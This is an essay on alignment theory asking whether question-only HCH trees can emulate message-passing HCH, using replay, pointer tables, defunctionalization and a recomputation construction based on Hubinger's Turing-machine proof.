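# Can HCH Trees That Only Ask Questions Emulate Message Passing?

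## Two kinds of HCH: questions only, and messages with pointers

HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", is an idealized procedure for answering questions. A human receives a question and may consult a machine before she replies. The machine answers every question exactly as that human would if she had access to the same machine. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them), described HCH in January 2016. He wanted a precise definition of what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for, though he conceded that HCH had plenty of problems as such a definition. Nobody can build HCH, because the chain of consultations never ends, but real systems can approximate it.

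The name HCH covers two procedures. In "weak HCH", a copy of the human gets a question, perhaps asks some questions of its own, answers, and is gone. In "strong HCH", copies stay available for further messages, and a message can contain pointers, which are short tokens that stand for a text or another copy. Writers often leave out the adjective, which causes confusion. Alex Zhu wrote in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas, that most people took plain "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. The descriptive names question-only HCH and message-passing HCH avoid this confusion.

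### A tree of questions

Let H be the human, and let A(q) be the answer that question-only HCH returns to a question q. The definition then comes down to one equation:

A(q) = H(q, A)

The answer to q is whatever H replies when she can look up A's answer to any other question. Evan Hubinger derived the same condition for a machine learning model in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He showed that perfectly training a model M to imitate a human who has M's help gives M(q) = H(q, M).

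The equation determines an answer only when every chain of questions ends. If H responds to a question by asking the same question, the tree grows forever and returns nothing. The research non-profit Ought dealt with this by adding a budget. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, H has 15 minutes for her task, and the whole tree may make at most n calls to H. Each copy decides how much of her budget a subquestion may use, and learns how much it used when the answer comes back. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

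Ought illustrates the tree with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" H does not do the multiplication herself. She asks for 300 × 5019, which is the subquestion Ought names, and she could complete the split by asking for 51 × 5019. A separate copy of H handles each, and those copies can split their own questions further:

```
351 × 5019 = 1,761,669
├── 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700
│   └── 3 × 5019 = 15,057
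└── 51 × 5019 = 255,969
    ├── 50 × 5019 = 250,950
    └── 1 × 5019 = 5,019
```

The copy who is asked "3 × 5019" doesn't know that her answer is part of a multiplication by 351. Neither does the copy above her, who appends two zeros to the answer and passes it up. Only the H at the top knows that 1,505,700 and 255,969 are parts of the same product, and she only has to add them.

### The question-only rules

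Stated exactly, the rules of question-only HCH are these:

- A node begins as a fresh copy of H, always in the same starting state, and receives one question as a finite piece of plain text.
- H may ask subquestions one after another, also in plain text. Each starts a new node, and its answer comes back as plain text before H goes on, so she can word a later subquestion in the light of earlier answers.
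- H returns one answer in plain text, and the node then ceases to exist.
- Nothing else passes between nodes. Two copies working for the same parent cannot talk to each other, and no copy can leave notes for another outside the questions and answers.

If H is deterministic, a node's answer depends only on the wording of its question, so the same question gets the same answer anywhere in the tree. In a May 2018 talk on its experiments with people, Ought likewise described the human as a stateless map from contexts to actions, with no hidden memory building up across contexts.

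"No memory" means that a node remembers nothing after it has answered. While she is still working, H remembers her own question and the answers she has collected. This is harmless in the ideal version, where subquestions take no time, but it causes trouble with real people, because the 15 minutes would run out while H waited for her subordinates. Stopping the clock during the wait would give H extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and also change the worker. One person works up to the first subquestion, and another takes over when the answer arrives, seeing the question, the answer and any notes. Anything the first worker did not write down is lost. Ought thought this was probably acceptable, as long as workers can add notes.

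Clearing up misunderstandings also takes extra work under these rules. Suppose H asks a copy how large a certain lake is, and the copy wonders whether H wants the area or the volume. The copy cannot ask and wait for a reply, so she has to guess, cover both readings, or return "area or volume?" as her answer, which ends her run. In the last case, H must ask again with better wording, and a new copy starts from the beginning.

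### Pointers

Plain text limits what a question can be about. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements. The question would have to contain the whole list, which no human can read in the 15 minutes she has, so the tree fails at its top node before H has divided the task. The Ought talk adds that H cannot ask why the protagonist of a book crashed the car if the question has to contain the whole book, and she cannot delegate writing a long essay if the answer has to contain the whole essay.

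A pointer gets around this by letting H hold a text without reading it. In Ought's scheme, H puts square brackets around parts of her message. If she writes "What is [300] × [5019]?", the next copy sees something like "What is #1 × #2?" That copy can open #1 and find 300, or she can use #1 in a subquestion of her own without learning what it stands for. A text behind a pointer may itself contain pointers, so a long list can be written as its first element and a pointer to the rest.

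H can use pointers to sort the million elements with merge sort. She receives "Sort #1". If the list has only one element, she returns it. Otherwise she asks a copy to divide #1 into two halves and gets back #2 and #3. She asks for each half to be sorted and gets back #4 and #5. Then she asks another copy to merge #4 and #5 into one sorted list. This copy opens both lists just far enough to see their first elements, picks the smaller, and asks another copy to merge what remains. She replies with the smaller element followed by a pointer to the merged remainder.

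It takes about twenty rounds of halving to reduce a million elements to single ones, and up to about twenty million comparisons to merge them again. That requires a huge number of calls to H, but if the elements are short, no copy reads more than a line or two at a time. Pointers break a task too large for H to receive into a very long series of tasks that she can do easily.

The text behind a pointer never changes. Sorting the list at #1 leaves #1 as it was and produces a new pointer to the sorted list. Ought chose this design, which is common in functional programming, because it keeps H's job simple to describe. Her job is to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that called her. If she could change data that other copies of H were using elsewhere in the tree, she would also need to know who they were and what they expected to find.

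### Follow-up messages, and what "strong" means

With pointers to data, each exchange is still one question and one answer. Message-passing HCH also allows pointers to agents, where an agent is a copy of H together with everything that copy has seen and said so far. Ought credits this idea to Christiano's post "Strong HCH" and describes it as follows. H first obtains a pointer, @1, to an agent that has not yet received any message. She sends @1 a question and gets back a reply and a pointer, @2, to the same agent after the exchange. If she sends a follow-up to @2, she gets another reply and a pointer, @3.

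All three pointers remain valid. H can return to @2 and try a different follow-up, and the agent she reaches will remember the first exchange but not the conversation that led to @3. H can therefore fork conversations as often as she likes. She can also put an agent pointer into a message, such as "Ask @2 whether the argument in #5 holds", which lets the recipient consult an agent that somebody else briefed. In the lake example, the copy replies "area or volume?", H answers "area", and the copy continues from where she left off.

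All this assumes that H can return to an earlier state of mind on demand, as a program can resume from a saved file. Ought points out that real people cannot do this, but HCH is an ideal, so we can assume that H can.

Other writers have described the strong version differently, and the differences are not only a matter of wording:

| Description | Can H return to a copy? | What can a message contain? | Can anything change in place? |
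|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, crediting Christiano | Yes, to any earlier state of it | Text, pointers to data, pointers to agents | No |
| Zhu | Copies communicate with each other directly | Not specified | Yes, copies read and write a shared external memory |
| Hubinger | Not part of the definition | Text and pointers to text, which may hold more pointers | No |

Hubinger's version is the leanest. It keeps the single question and single answer, and it allows "strong" messages only in the sense that they can refer to texts of any size. This was enough for his purpose, which was to find out how hard a problem each version can solve. His proofs have H carry out one step of a computer program at a time, and for that she needs access to a large store of data but no conversation partner. (His lower bounds, as *Weak HCH accesses EXP* updates them, are all problems solvable in exponential time for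 plain text and all decidable problems with pointers.)

The real disagreement is over Zhu's shared memory. If any copy can overwrite a note that a distant copy will read later, an answer depends on who wrote to the memory first as well as on the messages that led to it. This is hard to dismiss as a misreading of Christiano, because he endorsed Zhu's FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views and had no major disagreements with it, though he might have expressed many small points differently. Zhu admitted that he was somewhat confused about how HCH would accumulate knowledge in such a memory. He may have used the phrase "shared memory" loosely, to mean copies working on a common body of text.

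The version in Ought's account is the best one to work with. It includes Hubinger's version as the special case in which H sends no follow-ups. It can also do most of what a shared memory would do, because H can send a pointer to the current version of a notebook and get back a pointer to the next version. The order of the changes is then visible in the messages, whereas with a shared memory it would depend on chance or on an extra rule about who writes when. Message-passing HCH therefore means the question-only rules with two additions. H may send further messages to any agent whose pointer she holds, and every message or reply may contain pointers to data and to agents, neither of which ever changes.

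### Why the message format matters

The choice between the two versions matters in practice for iterated amplification, a training scheme that Christiano proposed and Ought explains in its talk. A human first answers questions with the help of a few assistants, which makes the group more capable than she is alone but also slower (amplification). Developers then train a machine-learning model to give the group's answers at the speed of a single system (distillation), and the human gets copies of that model as her new assistants. After n rounds, if each round works, the latest model approximates a tree with on the order of 2ⁿ nodes, without anyone having to run the tree. Which tree it approximates depends on the message format. A model that learns from plain questions and answers approximates A(q). In the message-passing format, the model must also continue earlier conversations and work with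 tokens whose contents it has not seen. If H can return to one capable agent again and again, she may also stop dividing problems and just keep that agent thinking, which removes the small steps that a person could have checked. According to Ought, keeping questions and answers short also makes automation easier and reduces one class of potential security vulnerabilities. If question-only trees could produce the same results, designers would have good reason to prefer them.

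### The question in exact form

Suppose H is deterministic and a run of the message-passing tree starts from a plain-text question q. During the run, copies of H create agents, send messages, open pointers and reply. After finitely many of these steps, the H at the top gives a plain-text final answer a. Is there a question-only tree that starts from q and ends in a?

A tree that only asks questions can trivially imitate any single run, because a tree with one node in which H happens to write down a would qualify. A useful imitation needs one set of instructions for H, fixed in advance, that produces the right answer for every q on which the message-passing tree finishes. H is the same person with the same abilities in both trees, but she acts differently when following these instructions. She has to put into her questions whatever the message-passing tree would have kept in an agent's memory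 or behind a pointer, or find a way to recover it when she needs it. Either method takes extra resources, measured by the length of the longest question or answer, the number of calls to H, and the time each copy spends reading.

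## Writing the conversation and the data into each question

A question-only tree can imitate an agent with a memory by writing the memory into each question. To continue a conversation, H asks a new question that contains everything said so far, and a fresh copy of H reads it and continues from there. In programming, serializing means writing the past of a computation down as text. Replay means restoring an agent by showing a fresh copy its full record. The method can cover every feature of message-passing HCH, but the questions keep growing, and late in a long run H spends most of her time reading what earlier copies have already read.

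### Follow-up messages

In the lake example, the copy who returned "area or volume?" is gone, so H cannot reply to that copy. H can instead ask a new copy: "A caller asked you how large the lake is. You replied 'area or volume?' The caller now says 'area'. What do you reply?" The new copy gives the area.

Each agent pointer in Ought's scheme becomes text in this way. In Ought's example, H asks @1 for the size of a football field and learns that an American field measures 4,351 square metres. She then asks @2, "What about a soccer field?", and gets 7,140 square metres. In the question-only tree, @1 is an empty transcript, @2 is a transcript of one exchange, and @3 is a transcript of two. "What about a soccer field?" means little on its own, but a copy who reads it after the first exchange can tell that H wants an area. H can also fork the conversation by going back to @2 and asking about a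 tennis court. This question begins with the football exchange, as the soccer question did, and leaves out the soccer exchange.

An agent usually knows more than the messages contain. Ought's agent finds out that an American football field is 109.1 metres long before she replies with the area, and H never sees that number. If H's next message is "And how long is it?", a copy who has only the messages must look the length up again. To prevent this, each copy can return two things, her reply and an updated record of everything she has seen and done. With r for the record and m for the new message,

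A(r, m) = (reply, r′)

where r′ is r plus m, the copy's subquestions, their answers and her reply. H keeps r′ and puts it into her next question. Ought uses a question of this shape for dialogues with a user outside the tree. It refers to the transcript and the current state, and asks for the next message and the next state.

H can also put her own record into a subquestion, which may save the copy from having to ask back. In a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Vaniver suggested passing on "the whole stack trace so far", meaning the chain of questions that led to the current one. A copy could then notice that A depends on B, B on C, and C on A again. Ought similarly suggests that a copy who doesn't know which unit her parent wants could consult the record of the computation above her instead of sending the parent a message. The copy with the lake could do the same. She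 could even replay her caller without ending her own run, by giving the caller's record to a new copy and asking "area or volume?" But if every level adds its record, a question ten levels down contains ten records.

### What a transcript leaves out

Replay gives the right result if a copy of H who reads the record of a conversation does what the agent who had that conversation would have done. This assumes that H is deterministic, so that she always responds the same way to the same transcript, and that reading about a conversation puts her in the same position as remembering it.

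Real people do not meet this condition. As Ought puts it, "Humans are not functional data structures". Ought handles this the same way it handles subquestions, by switching workers and treating a worker's workspace, the text in front of her, as her state. Different people then answer different messages to the same pointer. Whatever the first person did not write down is lost, and Ought relies on the workspace to give them roughly comparable states of mind. Ought's practical form of message-passing HCH is therefore already a form of replay, and a question-only tree can imitate it without losing anything more. The question-only tree can fall short only of the ideal form, in which the same mind resumes.

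A guessing game shows the gap. Suppose H asks an agent to think of a number from 1 to 100. The agent picks 37 and replies "ready". H's next message, "Is it above 50?", goes to a fresh copy whose transcript contains the word "ready" but no number. That copy can pick its own number and answer, and so can every later copy, as long as its number fits the earlier answers. The finished transcript looks like an ordinary game, even though the answers were never all about the same number.

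The first copy could fix this by writing "my number is 37" in her record, but the record goes back to H in plain text, and H has to guess the number. In the message-passing tree, the agent pointer would have hidden the number from H. To hide it here, H has to divide her job between two copies. One acts as a clerk, who stores the record and passes messages on without guessing. The other sees only the guesses and answers so far, and chooses the next guess.

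People's notes usually omit things that are harder to write down than a number, such as a growing doubt about an argument or a plan for the next few questions. The instructions can tell H to record doubts and plans before she replies, but this lengthens the record and still won't capture everything. Deletions lose more information. Ought points out that a single worker who edits a workspace has seen all its earlier versions, while a successor sees only the latest one. It suggests that designers could probably stop having a worker take several actions in her 15 minutes, and instead give H 15 minutes to choose one action for the current workspace. No worker would then have earlier steps to remember, and the only remaining assumption would be determinism.

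H may also answer at random. If she tosses a coin to choose between two equally good plans, a fresh copy could toss again and get the other plan. When the choice appears in a reply, recording the replies as well as the messages is enough, because the next copy then continues from the plan the agent proposed. The probability of a complete conversation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if any given record leads to the same probabilities for the next reply in both trees, each complete conversation has the same probability in both.

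Recording the replies does not help when a copy makes a choice she leaves out of her reply, or when copies in different parts of the tree must give the same answer to the same question. In these cases H can put a random seed, a string of random digits, into the question and have the copy use the digits in order whenever she would otherwise toss a coin. The answer then depends only on the text of the question. Two agents who should choose independently need different digits, or they will make the same choices whenever they face the same options.

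### Pointers to data

H can replace a pointer with the data it points to. If a message reads "What is #1 × #2?", she writes "What is 300 × 5019?" instead. This works for short texts, but it can fail badly when a text repeats the same parts many times. Let x₀ be a single word, and let each xᵢ₊₁ be the pair (xᵢ, xᵢ). Every step doubles the length, so x₃₀ has 2³⁰ words, a little over a billion. In the message-passing tree, H builds x₃₀ with thirty short messages.

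She can avoid the billion words by sending a numbered table of contents along with the question:

```
#0  = "yes"
#1  = (#0, #0)
#2  = (#1, #1)
 ⋮
#30 = (#29, #29)
```

The table has 31 rows. A copy who receives it with the question "How many words are in #30?" starts with one word at #0 and doubles thirty times instead of unpacking the whole text. If someone asks for the first word of #30, she only has to follow the first entry of each row down to "yes".

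Apart from the row numbers, such a table is never longer than the original question plus everything the copies have written during the run. A message can only contain pointers to texts that already existed when H wrote it, and those texts never change, so each text needs only one row and each row refers only to earlier rows. Pasting has no such limit, because the length can double at each step if each text contains two pointers.

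However, the table does not shorten material that does not repeat. Ought shows how H could read a novel a sentence or two at a time, with a pointer at the end of each passage to the next one. As a table, the novel has a row for every passage and is no shorter. H can leave out rows that the current question cannot reach, so a copy who has to sort the first half of a list does not need the second half. But the copy who receives the original task needs every row.

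Answers can contain pointers too, and then a copy returns the new rows with her reply. If two copies both start from the 31 rows above, each will call her first new row #31, and the two rows will usually have different contents. The caller has to renumber one of them, and every reference to it, before she adds both to her own table.

A subtler difference is that a copy in the message-passing tree decides which pointers to open, whereas a copy with the table in her question has everything in front of her, and what she reads may change what she does. Ought hopes that pointers could sometimes protect H from a text that would make her malfunction, by letting the tree analyse it piece by piece, but this protection is lost when the table is written into her question.

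It also makes memoization, the storing of answers for reuse, less effective. A copy finding the length of list #1 begins the same way for any nonempty list. Ought notes that as long as she has not opened the pointer, the tree can reuse her stored response for all of them. Once the contents are part of the question, each list makes a different question, and H has to answer every one.

The clerk from the guessing game solves both problems. She holds the table and asks another copy, "What is #1 × #2? What do you do first?" The copy answers "view #2". The clerk finds that row and asks again, adding that #2 is 5019. The copy she asks sees exactly what her counterpart in the message-passing tree would see, and that copy's stored responses can still be reused. The clerk only looks things up and copies them, but she must still be able to read the long question.

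### Pointers to agents

Replay turns an agent into a record, so a pointer to an agent can be one more row in the table. Ought gives an example in which H tells one agent to let two others, @2 and @3, debate a question, #1, and return a list of their arguments. In the question-only tree, the copy in charge of the debate receives the text of #1 and the records of @2 and @3. She asks a fresh copy to continue the record of @2 with an opening argument, and gets back the argument and the longer record. Then she gives that argument to another fresh copy with the record of @3. She keeps alternating, using the latest record on each side, until she has enough arguments for the list. If her caller may want to question the debaters afterwards, she also returns their final records.

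Designers of programming languages faced the same problem with functions. In a higher-order language, a program can pass one function to another, while in a first-order language it can pass only plain data. Reynolds (1998), in *Definitional Interpreters for Higher-Order Programming Languages*, a reprint of a 1972 conference paper, gives the example of a function that adds y to its argument. The function adds one if y is 1 when the program creates it, but the same code subtracts one if y is −1. To pass the function as data, the program has to include the value of y with it.

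A closure is a record of a function's code and the values it depends on, as Reynolds explains in *Definitional Interpreters Revisited* (1998). His own method, defunctionalization, replaces the code in each closure with a unique tag and moves the code to the places where the program applies functions. The program then passes around only tags and values, so it can be written in a first-order language.

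An agent in the message-passing tree corresponds to a function, and its record corresponds to the stored values. The tag is unnecessary because the agents are all the same H and differ only in what they have seen and said. Applying a function corresponds to asking A to continue a record with a new message.

Nielsen (2000), in *A Denotational Investigation of Defunctionalization*, observed that programmers had used the method widely although nobody had proved it correct. He proved, for a typed functional language, that defunctionalization preserves the meaning of every program that terminates. This restriction doesn't matter here because the question about HCH also concerns only runs that finish. But the proof does not extend to people, because a human agent's record contains only what she wrote down, whereas a closure contains every outside value that the function needs. Reynolds could also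 rely on a purely applicative language, one without assignments or jumps, where the same function with the same arguments always has the same effect. Treating H the same way again requires the determinism assumption.

### Shared memory and messages between siblings

Suppose agents A and B must each send a number to a third agent, C, who will add them. Under Ought's rules this does not work directly, because agents never change in place. If A and B both send to the same pointer, A's message leads to a version of C that has only A's number, and B's leads to another that has only B's. Their caller can solve this by passing the numbers on herself, first A's to C and then B's to the new version of C. In Zhu's version, which has shared memory, C would receive both numbers.

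A question-only tree can also imitate the shared version if one question contains the whole configuration. The tree would lose nothing, because that question would include every agent's record, any undelivered messages, the shared memory, and whose turn it is.

 

The copy who receives the configuration c carries out one step, writes down the new configuration, and asks about that:

A(c) = A(step(c))

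This goes on until a copy finds that the next step is the final answer. She returns it, and the copies above her pass it up unchanged. The method corresponds to store-passing in programming. An interpreter written in a purely applicative language cannot overwrite anything, so it hands the memory to each step as an argument and gets an altered memory back. Reynolds took on the same task when he set out to define languages with assignment in a purely applicative language.

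In Hubinger's first proof about question-only HCH, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, H imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. She writes the machine's whole configuration into each question as p:s:L:x:R, where p is the problem, s is the machine's internal state, x is the symbol it is currently reading, and L and R are the tape to the left and right. She works out one step. If the machine accepts or rejects, she returns that result, and otherwise she asks about the new configuration. Her answer is correct when one step remains. If it is correct with k steps left, it is also correct with k + 1, because she returns whatever the next copy told her. Working out the step takes a fixed amount of time, but she also has to copy L and R, so the proof covers only machines whose tape length stays polynomial in the length of the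 problem. With pointers she would handle only the part of the tape next to x.

The example with A, B and C takes seven questions if a clerk holds the configuration and a separate copy plays each agent:

| No. | Who asks | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user | Add the number of days in a leap year to the number of hours in a week. | 534 |
| 2 | Copy 1 | A must send C the number of days in a leap year. B must send C the number of hours in a week. C must add the two numbers and has none yet. It is A's turn. What is the final answer? | 534 |
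| 3 | Copy 2 | You are A. You must send C the number of days in a leap year. What do you send? | 366 |
| 4 | Copy 2 | A is done. B must send C the number of hours in a week. C must add the two numbers and has 366. It is B's turn. What is the final answer? | 534 |
| 5 | Copy 4 | You are B. You must send C the number of hours in a week. What do you send? | 168 |
| 6 | Copy 4 | A and B are done. C must add the two numbers and has 366 and 168. It is C's turn. What is the final answer? | 534 |
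| 7 | Copy 6 | You are C. You must add the two numbers you have, 366 and 168. What is your answer? | 534 |

Copy 2 cannot ask question 4 until she has the answer to question 3, because question 4 contains the number 366 from that answer. B therefore waits for A, although their tasks are unrelated. In the message-passing tree, both could work at once. If each agent needs 15 minutes, C has both numbers after 15 minutes with message passing and after 30 minutes with questions alone. If a thousand agents each send C one number, C waits 15 minutes with message passing and 250 hours with questions alone. The ideal HCH has no such delay because its subquestions take no time, but Ought wants real systems to run in parallel wherever possible when a task needs many hours of human work.

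H could try to save time by asking for A's step and B's step together. She would then have to merge two configurations, one in which C has 366 and one in which C has 168. This is easy for a sum. But suppose the shared memory contains a counter at 5, and A and B are each supposed to add one. Both return a configuration with the counter at 6, and neither shows that the right value is 7. Reynolds makes a similar point about programs. The order of evaluation within an expression has practically no effect in a purely applicative language, but it matters once the language has imperative features such as assignment, so he fixes the order from left to right. H's instructions also need a fixed order, such as delivering the oldest undelivered message first.

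Some of the work can still be done in parallel. Questions 3 and 5 do not depend on each other, so a clerk could ask both at once and then enter the two results in the fixed order. This helps whenever several agents can act without waiting to hear from one another, but the configuration must still be updated one step at a time.

### The cost of rereading

A live agent reads each message once. A tree that uses replay reads the first message again for every later one. Suppose that H and an agent have a conversation of n exchanges, and that each exchange, a message with its reply, has 300 words. The question for exchange number k contains up to 300k words, so all the questions together contain up to 300 × n(n + 1)/2:

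| Exchanges | Longest question (words) | Total reading with replay (words) | Total in a live dialogue (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 16,500 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 382,500 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 60,000 | 6,030,000 | 60,000 |

Doubling the number of exchanges roughly quadruples the reading. At 200 exchanges, the copies read about a hundred times as much as the participants in a live dialogue, and the last copy has to read 60,000 words before replying, far more than anyone reads in 15 minutes. These figures include only the messages. Full records are longer because they also contain subquestions and private notes. H also has to copy the record into each new question, and any copying mistake stays in every later question. Memoization does not help, because each question is longer than the last, so none repeats.

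The single configuration requires even more reading when many agents take part. If 100 agents each have a 600-word record and act ten times, a copy must read all 60,000 words at each of the 1,000 steps. That makes 60 million words in total, even if the records don't grow. If the agents had no shared memory and H replayed each one separately, the same steps would require reading 600,000 words. Putting agents into a single configuration is therefore worthwhile only if they have to affect one another while they work.

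Most of this reading is wasted, since a typical step depends on only a small part of the record. H can avoid it by giving past steps short names and asking for their contents again when she needs them. The later proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* uses this method to avoid copying the tape.

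## Asking again instead of carrying the state

A question can refer to a past value instead of including it. For example, H can ask "What did the agent write at step 40?", and a fresh copy works out the answer from the beginning. This method, called recomputation, keeps the questions short however long the run becomes, but different copies repeat the same work, often an astronomical number of times.

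### A machine whose past H can look up

Hubinger used recomputation in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (July 2020), with help from Sam Eisenstat on part of the proof. In Hubinger's earlier proof, H copied a Turing machine's whole tape into every question, which works only while the tape is short enough to read. He now wanted to cover machines that run for exponentially many steps and may fill an exponentially long tape.

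A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each cell, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. It also has a state, taken from a short fixed list, and a table of rules. At every step the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in the table. The table gives the symbol to write in that cell, the new state, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right, or not at all. The machine stops when it enters an accept state or a reject state.

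A single step changes at most one cell. To find out what the machine looks like near the head after step i, H therefore needs only a few facts about step i − 1. Hubinger gives her two kinds of question, both of which begin with the original problem p:

- p:i asks for the machine's state and the symbol under the head after i steps.
- p:i:j asks for the symbol j cells to the right of the head after i steps, or to the left if j is negative.

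To answer p:i, H asks p:i−1 for the previous state and the symbol under the head, and p:i−1:−1 and p:i−1:1 for the symbols on either side. The answers tell her the new state and the symbol now under the head. To answer p:i:j, she asks p:i−1, works out how the head moved, and asks about the same cell using its position relative to the previous head position. The step number falls by one each time, so every chain of questions ends at step 0, which H answers directly.

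H first calculates an upper limit on the number of steps the machine can take and asks for the state at that step. She doesn't need the exact number, because the machine's state doesn't change after it stops.

The idea had already come up in a comment on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. The commenter sketched a proof using yes-or-no questions about whether a certain cell held a certain symbol at a given moment, or whether the head was on a certain cell. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing his own version.

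### Two rules that need correcting

Two of Hubinger's published rules give wrong answers on an ordinary Turing machine. One has H return the empty symbol for every cell at step 0, so the machine starts on a blank tape and gives the same result for every input. The input is part of p, which is part of every question, so H can easily avoid this by reading the symbol off the input and returning a blank for cells outside it.

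The other mistake is in the rule for the cell the head has just left. Suppose the head writes X over a 1 and moves right. The cell to its left should now contain X. Under the published rule, H asks for the state and symbol at the previous step and returns that symbol, which is the 1 the machine just overwrote. She should return the new symbol specified by the table. Under the published rule, a machine that moves after every write can never read anything it has written, so it can do no more than a device with a small fixed memory.

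Both rules would be correct for a special kind of machine, one that has the input built into its table and never writes a new symbol and moves in the same step. Any Turing machine can be converted to this form at the cost of some extra states and steps. But Hubinger doesn't mention a conversion, and he uses one machine for all inputs. In any case the theorem survives, because the repairs add almost nothing to H's work:

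| Question | What H does |
|---|---|
| p:0 | Returns the starting state and the first symbol of the input. |
| p:0:j | Returns the input symbol in that cell, or a blank if the cell lies outside the input. |
| p:i | Asks p:i−1 and looks up the rule. If the head stays, she returns the new state and the written symbol. If it moves by h, she asks p:i−1:h and returns the new state and that symbol. |
| p:i:j | Asks p:i−1 and looks up the written symbol and the move h. If j + h = 0, she returns the written symbol. Otherwise she asks p:i−1:(j + h) and returns the answer. |

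Here h is −1 for a move left, 1 for a move right and 0 for no move. The sum j + h is needed because H counts cells from the head. If the head moves right, for example, cell 2 after the move was cell 3 before it. If all the answers for step i − 1 are correct, the answers for step i are also correct, because H applies the correct rule to the one cell that changes and copies the others. The answers for step 0 are correct, so by induction all the answers are correct.

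The table also lets H ask fewer questions. Hubinger's H asks for both neighbouring cells, although the head can move to only one of them. Once H has looked up the rule in the table, she knows which cell she needs.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) uses the same construction in a different field and gets both of these points right. It studies a language model that can call fresh copies of itself and gets back only their answers, which is a question-only tree with a model in H's place. The construction numbers the cells from a fixed point on the tape, so it needs a separate question for the position of the head. It also doesn't use Hubinger's upper limit. A copy asks for the state at step t, returns the verdict if the machine has stopped, and otherwise asks another copy to continue from step t + 1.

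### Three steps by hand

The following machine accepts any input that begins with two 1s. It marks the first cell, checks the second, and goes back to the mark. A simpler machine could do this without a mark, but the mark makes the difference between the two sets of rules visible.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | X | right | look |
| look | 1 | 1 | left | back |
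| back | X | X | none | accept |

In every other case the machine rejects. On the input 11, it writes X in the first cell and moves right, finds a 1 in the second cell and moves left, then finds the X and accepts. The question-only tree reaches the same result from the other end:

```
State and symbol at step 3?              accept, X
└── State and symbol at step 2?          back, X
    ├── State and symbol at step 1?      look, 1
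    │   ├── State and symbol at step 0?  start, 1
    │   └── Cell 1 at step 0?            1
    └── Cell −1 at step 1?               X
        └── State and symbol at step 0?  start, 1
```

The copy who gets the question about step 2 first learns that the machine was in state "look" and read a 1 at step 1. According to the table, the head then moves left, so she asks what was in the cell to the left at step 1. The copy who receives that question asks about step 0 and learns that the head started on this cell, wrote an X there and moved right, so she returns X.

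Under the published rule, she would have returned 1. The copy above her would then have reported state "back" and symbol 1, and the machine would have rejected an input it should accept. With a blank starting tape, it would have rejected the input at the first step.

No copy sees the whole tape, and each question contains at most the problem and two small numbers. But two copies ask about step 0 without knowing about each other, though this hardly matters in a tree of seven questions.

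### Event numbers as pointers

The method also works for message-passing HCH. This extension is an original derivation based on Hubinger's proof and Ought's rules for pointers, and it has not been published or peer reviewed.

An event is one decision by one copy of H to send a message, open a pointer, or reply. Under Ought's rules, H waits for an answer before she goes on, so the events of a run have a definite order and H can number them from 0. A pointer to a text then becomes the number of the event in which somebody wrote that text, and a pointer to an agent becomes the number of the event in which that agent last replied. If one message contains several texts, H can add a second number, as in "event 12, part 2".

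In the question-only tree, H asks "What happened at event t?" and puts the original question q in front of it. The answer has three parts:

- what the acting copy had in front of her, with an event number for every pointer
- what she did
- the event at which her caller sent the message she is working on

To find the answer, a clerk asks what happened at event t − 1. This tells her who acts next and whether she has to ask about one more event:

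| What happened at event t − 1 | Who acts at event t | The other event to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| H sent a message to a new agent | The new agent, who sees only the message | None |
| H sent a message to an existing agent | That agent, who sees the message and whatever she saw and said before | The agent's last reply |
| H opened a pointer | The same copy, who now also sees the text | The event at which somebody wrote the text |
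| H replied | The caller, who now also sees the reply | The event at which the caller sent her message |

The clerk now knows what the acting copy sees. She puts this into a question to another copy, "This is what you see. What do you do?", and adds the answer to the record of event t. Her instructions don't need to explain how H makes decisions, because they treat H's step as a black box that takes in text and returns an action. Yang and colleagues set up their general model in the same way, with a fixed controller that does the bookkeeping and can query language models and tools, whose answers they take as given.

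The clerk should also hide the event numbers from the copy she asks. In the message-passing tree, that copy would see "#1" and "#2". If the copy saw a 30-digit number instead, she might act differently, and she could tell roughly how long the run had lasted.

The lake conversation shows how this works:

| Event | Who acts | What she does | Events the clerk asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | Sends a new agent "How large is the lake?" | None |
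| 1 | Agent | Replies "Area or volume?" | 0 |
| 2 | H | Sends the same agent "Area" | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | Agent | Replies "580 square kilometres" | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | H | Gives the final answer, "580 square kilometres" | 3 and 2 |

At event 3 the agent needs to remember that she offered a choice between area and volume. The question given to the clerk contains only q and the number 3, not a transcript, so the clerk finds this out by asking about event 1.

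The run's final answer is correct for the same reason as in the Turing machine proof. If the tree gives the right answer for all events before t, the clerk presents H with the same text she would see in the message-passing tree, and H makes the same decision.

The copy at the top doesn't know in advance how many events there will be, so she can ask about events 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until she reaches one beyond the end of the run. Under the instructions, every copy asked about an event beyond the end repeats the final answer. A run of 10³⁰ events takes only about a hundred such questions.

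### What the derivation assumes

H must be deterministic, and recomputation depends on this more than replay does. In replay, H makes each choice once and later copies read it from the transcript, whereas in recomputation many copies work out the same event separately. If H tosses a coin at event 12, one branch of the tree may continue from heads and another from tails, and the final answer may combine pieces of two different runs. A random seed in the question still solves this, provided the instructions tie each digit of the seed to an event number.

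There must also be a limit on how much a copy is shown at any one event. Recomputation removes the tape, the shared table and the other agents' records from the question, but it does not shorten what an agent has to remember to make her next decision. If she remembers a long conversation in full, the clerk must still show all of it to the copy who continues for her.

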